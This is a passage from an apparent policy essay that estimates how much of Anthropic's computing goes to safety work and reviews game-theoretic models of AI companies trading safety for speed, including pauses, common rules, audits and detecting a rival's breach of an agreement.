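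The 6% leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of the company's total was lower. Anthropic's prospectus helps show how much lower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the 2026 amount went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Neither the total nor this split separates safety from other research.

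If the week in July was typical of the half-year, safety would have accounted for 3% to 6% of Anthropic's total computing costs, or about $270 million to $540 million in six months. The lower figure applies if research and development made up just over half of the total, and the upper figure if it made up nearly all of it. That would be 1.7% to 3.3% of the company's revenue of $16.286 billion.

Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety computing. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, calculated that the company's computing and infrastructure costs had fallen from $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million. Doubling its safety computing would have cost at most about $330 million, or about a third of that profit.

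The larger cost may be in lost research, if the company has no spare chips to buy. Suppose that Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research computing from 6% to 12%, that everything else was capability research, and that all the extra chips came from there. Capability research would fall from 94% to 88% of the total. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year. If computing power grows at the same rate, the delay in years is

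ln(94 ÷ 88) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 0.048,

or about 17 days. At any moment, Anthropic's capability researchers would have as much computing power as they would otherwise have had two and a half weeks earlier. Raising the safety share to 20% would put them about six weeks behind, and raising it to a third, as some researchers have proposed for research budgets, about three months behind. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, all these delays would be twice as long.

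The calculation probably overstates the loss, because some safety research also improves the product and because doubling a project's chips does not usually double its results. Still, it suggests that a company could give its safety researchers much more computing power and be delayed by weeks, but keeping a promise of one-fifth or one-third would require a bigger sacrifice. A seventeen-day delay could matter when two companies are about to release similar models, but would matter much less to a company with a lead of several months.

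Anthropic's legal form does little to help outsiders judge whether it spends enough on safety. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but this duty does not set a safety budget. Mowshowitz thinks the company used the prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, so its tone is weak evidence of what managers would do.

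No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable figure for the share of its computing power that goes to safety. OpenAI's monitoring overhead cannot be converted into such a share without knowing how much of the company's work the monitoring covers. OpenAI is also still private, so investors do not yet have a prospectus to examine, though Parekh expects it to go public in 2027. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also runs a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud service, so Alphabet's total research spending reveals little about DeepMind's budget and less about its safety teams.

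### Why outsiders cannot check the figures

Only the company sees the records of which jobs ran on its chips, and it decides which jobs count as safety work. Training on people's ratings is as hard to classify here as it is in staff counts, and it can use a lot of computing power. The safety share also depends on which week is measured. Suppose safety teams use 6 units every week. In a week when a large training run brings the company's research total to 100 units, their share is 6%. After the run ends and the total falls to 50, their share is 12%.

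Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk assessment staff's, and monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power. They could look at other weeks and question how the company classified particular jobs. Unless other developers do the same, comparisons between companies would still depend on each company's own definitions.

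*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a common method. Each company would log the chip-hours used by every job, along with details such as the chip type, model and user. It would then convert the different chips to a common unit, separate capability research from everything else, and publish the totals. The method is meant to verify a slowdown in capability research, which would give companies a strong reason to disguise such research as something else. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic logs would not be reliable given that incentive, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total computing power, an audit could confirm a large move of chips out of capability research and still miss the loss of a safety programme the size of Anthropic's.

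## Economic models of safety in a race

A company must decide how much to spend on safety without knowing exactly how much its rivals spend. Several researchers have modelled this decision as a game in which competitors trade safety for speed. These models can show when being careful would put a company at a disadvantage, but they don't measure what any real company has lost by it. Their results differ mostly because they start from different assumptions.

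### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

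A team gets a payoff of 1 if its project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The maximum *μ* reflects how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 point to its score, which is enough to catch up with any fully cautious rival if *μ* is 1. If *μ* is 3, a weak team may be too far behind for this to help.

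In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the situation in AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*. To find the equilibrium, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Its own victory is worth *s* and a rival's is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The gain is *ε* × *s* × *e* ÷ *μ*.
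- It would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The loss is *ε* ÷ *n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *s* = *μ* ÷ 2*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ* ÷ 2*e*.

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance of building a successful AI. But a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time, raising its chance of success to 53.6% (0.9 × 59.5%). Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, neither team gains by changing its safety level. Cutting to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of success from 25% to 23.8%, and raising it to 0.6 would lower it to 24.3%, because the team would lose more often. The chance of disaster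 is then 50%, and each team is half as likely to succeed as it would have been if both had taken full precautions.

### Numbers, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases. If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows every other's ability, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ* ÷ *e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If it chose any more safety, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

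The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas.

| Teams, enmity and maximum ability | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

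Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

In the model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and companies may have less of it than countries in an arms race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because moving first is not a strong advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy the firm depends on.

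Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. With high enmity, the race tends to be most dangerous when every team knows every team's ability. This would be an argument for secrecy between developers, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### Two opposing effects of information

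The case for secrecy rests on a strong assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed it, in work that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had posted as a draft the year before. They study two states instead of several teams and keep the trade-off between safety and speed, but they let the weaker side win by luck. A side whose score is higher by *L* wins with probability

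1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *L*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger side wins 52.5% of the time if *m* is 1, about 65% if *m* is 6, and 99.3% if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds to an infinite *m*.

Learning a rival's ability has two opposing effects. Competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, but those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. In a very decisive race the second effect is larger, so openness about ability is riskier than each side knowing only its own. In a less decisive race openness is safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch occurs at *m* = 6.

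The order switches because rivals who know they are well matched become much more careful as luck starts to matter, since cutting corners helps them only if a small lead is valuable. A side that doesn't know its rival's ability adjusts more slowly, and luck also lets weak competitors, who take the biggest risks, win more often. As in the older result, a race in which nobody knows even their own ability is still never more dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own.

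Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with military history. In the late 1950s the United States believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while it had 40 itself. This is a good example of secrecy driving a race, but it mainly shows a country building faster rather than taking fewer precautions. Their example of decisiveness is more relevant to safety. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the American project later went ahead with its first test although some of its physicists still feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

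The effect of AI companies disclosing more about their capabilities would depend on how decisive their race is, which is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. That describes much of the progress in language models, but some unexpected research advances let a smaller company catch up.

### When a disaster also destroys the winner

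In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, safety falls towards zero as *μ* does. In *AI races*, an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model with few assumptions to argue that an equilibrium with very low safety is unlikely. A disaster would destroy the winner along with everyone else, so a company that won without precautions would probably gain nothing. All the competitors would do better by, for example, drawing lots to decide who drops out, or enforcing an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

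In the two-team example, both teams would do better if they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, because the winner would have no reason to skimp on safety. Each team's chance of success would be 50% instead of 25%. But the loser would be tempted to start again in secret, so someone would have to enforce the result.

Whether very low safety can be an equilibrium depends on how much a small advantage improves a team's chance of winning. When *μ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally able, so a team can become nearly certain to win by taking slightly fewer precautions than its rival, with very little downside. The teams keep undercutting each other until no safety remains, an outcome both would hate. If luck plays a large part, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with a low *m*, a small cut in safety improves a team's chances only slightly, and Ord's conclusion is much more plausible.

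Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor and the risk depends entirely on the least careful one. A company that is more careful than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer, so all the competitors end up with equally weak precautions. If small advantages are decisive enough, they choose the weakest precautions possible, even when each of them values winning far less than it fears catastrophe. Choosing the weakest precautions is always one equilibrium, but less decisive contests may also have safer ones. Polborn notes that competitors might settle on the best of these, particularly if they choose one after another.

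Whether firms race also depends on the size of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. They risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits whenever the leader's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), low risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Firms with equal capability both pause when they are slightly beyond the safe level, but race when they are far beyond it. On this account, Ord's argument would hold for firms that expect serious danger, but firms that expect little danger would race even if they were wrong.

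Ord's argument also depends on what company leaders want. Losing might be tolerable, because a human rival who won would be unlikely to wipe out the losers. But a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing might see delay as a threat to their own life, and accept a risk that would make no sense for the company's shareholders. Both considerations appear in the discussion around *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

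### Short and long races

Companies make safety decisions throughout a race. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into *W* rounds of development and uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better. Safe players pay a small cost in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe players avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, *v*, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose their gains. Conditionally safe players begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first player to finish takes a large prize, which players share if they finish together.

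In a short race the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If everyone is unsafe, the players reach the prize *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The group does better with safety if *v* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ *v*.

But an unsafe player who faces a safe one gets the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is higher still:

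*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (3*v*).

For *v* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between these, the players would be better off if everyone were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. At a risk of 75%, for example, two safe players each have expected winnings of 0.5, as a fraction of the prize per round. An unsafe player gets 0.375 against a safe one and 0.1875 against another unsafe one, while a safe player gets nothing against an unsafe one. A player equally likely to meet either type therefore averages 0.25 by being safe and 0.28 by being unsafe. In Han and colleagues' calculations, unsafe players made up 81% of the population at this risk and disappeared when the risk was 90%.

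Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because a player who is safe for even one round falls behind. In a race of a million rounds, the final prize is small compared with the benefits of each round, and players have time to respond to each other. With the same 75% risk, unsafe players made up only 13% or 20% of the population, depending on how likely others were to detect them. Conditionally safe players did best when detection was unlikely.

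Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs outside rewards or penalties, but a long one may need little intervention. They add that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, similarly argues that people who believe there is a race may bring one about.

They also warn against regulating when the risk is below the first threshold, because the players then gain from being fast and unsafe. But this calculation includes only the players' gains and losses. In the example, a disaster risk of up to 33% for each unsafe developer would go unregulated. People outside the race who might be harmed would prefer a much lower limit.

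### The effect of more competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety, which makes this model the closest to the question of safety teams' resources. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and catastrophe is more likely.

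They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm races "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part.

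An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Ten equally matched companies could build AGI. There is a 20% chance of a disaster in which every company loses 100. If there is no disaster, the first company to build AGI gains 10. A company building AGI alone would expect to lose 12 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100), so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if the other nine are certain to go ahead, it expects to lose 20 by staying out and 19.2 by joining them, because joining gives it a one-in-ten chance of being first.

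Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can still lower the risk, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. When the number of firms is above the critical number, it raises the risk. They also find that a firm can benefit from unilateral restraint if it can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too. It would be difficult to convince rivals with a promise as vague as the Superalignment pledge.

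In Polborn's earlier model, the number of competitors has the opposite effect. Companies are most reckless when two compete, and additional competitors make all of them less reckless, provided that winning is worth less to a company than avoiding the catastrophe. When many companies compete, a slight loosening of precautions is less likely to change who wins. The benefit of loosening them is proportional to (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*², where *N* is the number of competitors, and this expression falls from 0.25 with two to 0.16 with five. If winning is worth more than avoiding the catastrophe, a third competitor increases recklessness.

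The results probably differ because of the models' assumptions more than any difference of opinion about AI, since Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper. In the earlier model, precautions require no direct spending and only make the product weaker, while in the later one they use resources that could have sped up development. The later assumption better fits the competition for chips and researchers. But a merger of two frontier developers would reduce risk in one model and might increase it in the other, so neither is a firm basis for a policy on the number of companies.

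### Companies that build on a model

Most businesses that sell AI products pay a frontier developer for access to its model and adapt it to their own use. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market with one developer and several such businesses, for example travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agency can pay for additional safety training to make such errors rarer.

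Competition here encourages safety because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Since part of its gain comes at their expense, each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The developer may invest too little in safety training because the training benefits every agency at once, but the developer must bargain with each agency over the access fee and captures only part of the value. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for a safer model, but separate negotiations give them no way to do so. This shortfall arises with only one developer, so it isn't caused by a race between developers.

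In Tsoy's model, adding competitors can lower the level of safety that each agency aims for. Suppose that the agencies' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. According to Tsoy's formulas, two agencies would aim for 15% more safety than would maximise industry profit, and five agencies would aim for 53% more. But each of the five would aim for about 17% less safety than each of the two, because competition reduces their profits and leaves each with less business to protect.

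Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful and that the firms deploying the model pay for its accidents. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that insults customers, but not for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

Much of the disagreement is about how much being first is worth, whether safety slows a company down, and who bears the harm. The table shows how much each of these matters through small changes to the two-team example. As before, no team knows any team's ability and *μ* = 1. Two of the changes add to the model. In one, complete safety lowers a team's score by *t* points instead of 1, so the equilibrium becomes *s* = *μ* ÷ (*t* × *e* × *n*). In the other, the winner keeps part of its gains after a disaster.

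| Assumption | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 50% |
| A rival's success is half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5) | 1 | 0% |
| Complete safety costs three-quarters as much speed | 0.67 | 33% |
| Complete safety costs half as much speed | 1 | 0% |
| The winner keeps a fifth of its gains after a disaster | 0.25 | 75% |
| The winner keeps a third of its gains after a disaster | 0 | 100% |

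Enmity in today's AI market is probably well below 1, because second place is still valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large businesses, and customers can use more than one model. But leaders who think the first company to reach AGI will gain a permanent advantage would act as though enmity were much higher. The same company might therefore compete much more recklessly over the system it expects to settle the race than over this year's products.

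Safety measures differ in how much they slow a company down. The 17-day delay from doubling Anthropic's safety computing corresponds to a small *t*, and a long pause in training corresponds to a large one. The dangers predicted by the race models therefore matter most for a pause. Alignment research that improves the product could even have a negative *t*, and a selfish company would then do as much of it as it could.

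The original example is probably too optimistic about safety because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, which is true of human extinction but not of most accidents. A company whose model helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack might pay compensation and lose some customers, but keep most of its business. In the example, a winner that would keep even a third of its gains after a disaster takes no precautions.

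## Models of one developer's restraint against a rule for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan compares the effect of one developer slowing down alone with the effect of a common rule. The model has three developers, each of which divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stood to gain. They compete for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

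The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. The race then takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes to mean a loss of control over AI. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project offered these figures only as an example.

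Slowing down gives safety research more time. In the model, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. But slower developers also stay longer at each dangerous stage. Halving research from 50% to 25% of computing power lengthens the race only from 18 to 22.1 months, because total computing power keeps doubling every six months and extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

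### Why a racing developer refuses another month

Gan sums the danger over the whole race into a cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Gan reports a 0.01 fall in *H* as 1%.

Suppose a developer that is level with its two rivals considers taking one month longer. The delay costs it two things:

- It receives everything a month later, which costs 0.25% of the expected value at Gan's discount rate.
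- Its chance of the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. The prize is worth three times what each surviving developer keeps whether it wins or loses, so this costs about 2.5% of the expected value.

The developer therefore accepts the delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 2.75%. Each developer creates a third of the hazard, so if all three took the extra month, the total would fall by three times as much, or about 8.3%. In general, a racing developer accepts another month if

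*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *V* is the fall in cumulative hazard when every developer takes the extra month, *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The prize is a fraction *π* of the total value at stake, and Gan sets *π* at one half. A month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by exp(*κ*), where *κ* is 0.075.

Under a common rule the developers arrive together, so a delay does not change anyone's chance of the prize. Another month of delay is worthwhile whenever *V* ≥ *r*, that is, when it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. The threshold for a developer in a race is 33 times as high. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference. The other 0.5 is an externality, since a developer that slows down also protects its rivals' stakes but gets nothing for it.

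Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so. The 7.5 points are therefore the amount competition would have to contribute to explain the assumed pace, not a measurement of competition in the real industry.

### One developer slows, or all of them do

The common rule with the best joint outcome for the three developers cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The race then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. This is close to a halt lasting almost six years. If the rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best share for capability research is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

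The table compares three levels of restraint. Gan reports all the columns except the last, which follows from the model's formulas.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk if all are | Restrained developer's chance of the prize when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
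| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

When one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of this drop comes from assuming that each developer creates a third of the hazard. Risk would still have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had not slowed at all. A real developer could create much more or less than a third of the hazard, so the 27% is not a reliable estimate of what OpenAI or Anthropic could achieve alone.

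The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. A small amount of restraint by one of three developers makes the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a small amount of restraint has no effect on rivals.

A developer that slows down alone gives up almost all its chance of winning the prize, but it is more likely to survive. By Gan's formulas, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth if it slows to 0.06% alone. If the rule binds everyone, each developer's expected payoff more than triples. A selfish company would therefore refuse to slow down alone but welcome a law that forced all three to do so.

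Either the contest or the externality would be fairly harmless alone. Without the contest, developers would put 0.33% of their computing power into research and the risk would be 12%. If developers still competed for the prize but each took full account of the hazard it created, research would be 3.1% and the risk 33%. The contest and the externality together produce the 50% research share, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed.

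Gan writes that developers could also reach the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard from its own research. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released.

Foreign rivals also limit what a common rule can achieve. If the rule binds only American companies, the United States is practising unilateral restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gains less and less from those discoveries as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. AI Futures Project also expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.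 A year is enough time for the rule that leaves a 47% risk, but not for the 69-month race that leaves a 6% risk.

The same effect could make restraint less of a disadvantage for a leading company whose rivals learn from its work, since its delay would slow them too. But Gan also finds that some domestic rules would raise the worldwide risk even while making the leading country's own development safer. These rules slow the leader late in the race, which lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

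### More safety work at the same speed

A company can expand its safety work without slowing down if it takes the computing power from customers. In Gan's three-developer model, raising every developer's safety share of computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. This is a slightly larger reduction than one developer achieves by almost stopping its capability research.

The developers cancel roughly a quarter of the improvement by racing faster. Safer systems make speed less dangerous, so the developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most that the 25% safety share allows. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 46% under the model's formulas. Most of the remaining danger comes from the original pace, which leaves little time for safety knowledge to build up. When a common rule also sets the pace, the 25% safety share brings the risk down to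 4.1%.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own pace and gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could lower the risk by leading to more or better safety work, but only about as much as a higher safety share does. Making the controls law would not change this unless the law also limited speed.

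This conclusion is persuasive about speed, but it is weak evidence about the value of audits because the model has no auditors, secret tests or releases that a company might cancel after a bad result. An audit that stopped one dangerous AI model could prevent a disaster without changing anyone's research share.

The model is also a poor guide to how much a company loses by funding its safety team. Gan fixes the safety share because the developers' payoffs include no revenue from customers during the race, so developers free to choose would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety. Real companies need that revenue to buy chips. Gan's single-developer model of computing budgets does count the loss from serving customers less. In that model, moving computing power from customers to safety still helps when the initial danger is only 25%, lowering it to 14%. But the model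 leaves out the loss of customers to rivals.

The assumed chance of catastrophe also affects the case for a common rule. When Gan lowers that chance at full speed to 25%, the racing threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest also matters less relative to the externality, so weakening competition for the prize would account for a smaller share of the reduction in risk.

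Below about 12%, the explanation fails altogether, because impatience and the externality would push developers beyond a 50% research share even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed race, so they may understate the figure the model needs. But a reader who accepts them would have little reason to accept the numbers for the 75% case.

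### What a delay costs the developer

Gan's formula for the contest can also put a price on delay. A developer that finishes *d* months after two level rivals wins the prize with probability

exp(−*κ* × *d*) ÷ (exp(−*κ* × *d*) + 2).

Gan applies the formula to a developer that is a year ahead and finds that it has a 55% chance of winning. The table applies the formula to delays, which Gan does not do, and shows the effect of halving or doubling *κ*. With no delay, the chance of winning is 33.3%.

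| Delay | Arriving early matters half as much | Gan's value | Arriving early matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.0% |
| 17 days | 32.9% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| 6 weeks | 32.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| 3 months | 30.9% | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| 12 months | 24.2% | 16.9% | 7.6% |

A year's delay halves the developer's chance, from 33% to about 17%. A six-week delay lowers it to 31%, and a delay of a few days makes almost no difference. Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks in late 2026, though a late start doesn't necessarily delay the finish by the same amount.

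By the earlier estimates, Anthropic's capability research would fall behind by 17 days, six weeks or three months if safety's share of research computing rose to 12%, 20% or a third, respectively. If those delays lasted until the end of the race, the company's chance of winning the prize would fall by about 1, 2 or 5 percentage points. Before counting any benefit from lower risk, its expected payoff would fall by about 1.5% with a 17-day delay, about 4% with a six-week delay and about 27% with a full-year delay.

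The calculation supports the view that a company can stay competitive with a much larger safety team but not through a long unilateral pause. However, it depends on a value of *κ* that Gan chose to fit an assumed pace, and it assumes that the prize is awarded only once, at the end. The formula leaves out the possibility that a company releasing a model six weeks late will immediately lose customers and have less money for the next model, and the possibility that it will gain customers who value caution.

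### When companies can hold back without a rule

Gan's developers choose one research share and keep to it. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond, so each might hold back for fear of restarting a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which two firms continually adjust their speed, gives exact conditions for this. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on where the risk from racing lies relative to two thresholds:

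(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*) × *α*.

If the risk is below the lower threshold, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace indefinitely, because either would gain by racing. If it is above the upper threshold, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the thresholds, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

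In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which lies between them. Relative to their initial profits, two level firms would each receive 0.40 by keeping pace with safety research and 0.345 by racing. A firm slightly ahead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, receives 0.340, about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That difference is enough to make it race, but it would slow down if it expected the rival to join it at the slower pace.

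The firms can sustain the slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. The threat works only if each firm notices the other's breach in time. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and a firm that races in secret for a period *L* builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can react. In the middle range, cheating is worthwhile if detection takes long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could speed up detection.

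This is a stronger argument for openness than Emery-Xu and colleagues' model offers. In that model, learning that a rival is close can make both sides less careful, but competitors choose their precautions only once and cannot punish a breach. Openness should therefore help more when companies can see a rival speed up and respond quickly than when they only learn how capable it is.

A firm that stops first takes a larger risk if it cannot restart. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that stopping is permanent and that the rival learns of it late. After one firm stops, its rival moves ahead and continues to endanger both. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop.

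When a firm can soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it has more reason to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. If trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and restore it only when detection becomes very fast.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Their answers match the middle range, in which firms prefer to slow down together but not alone. They are weak evidence that the industry is in that range, since an executive loses nothing by endorsing a pause he does not expect.

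### Subsidies for careful developers

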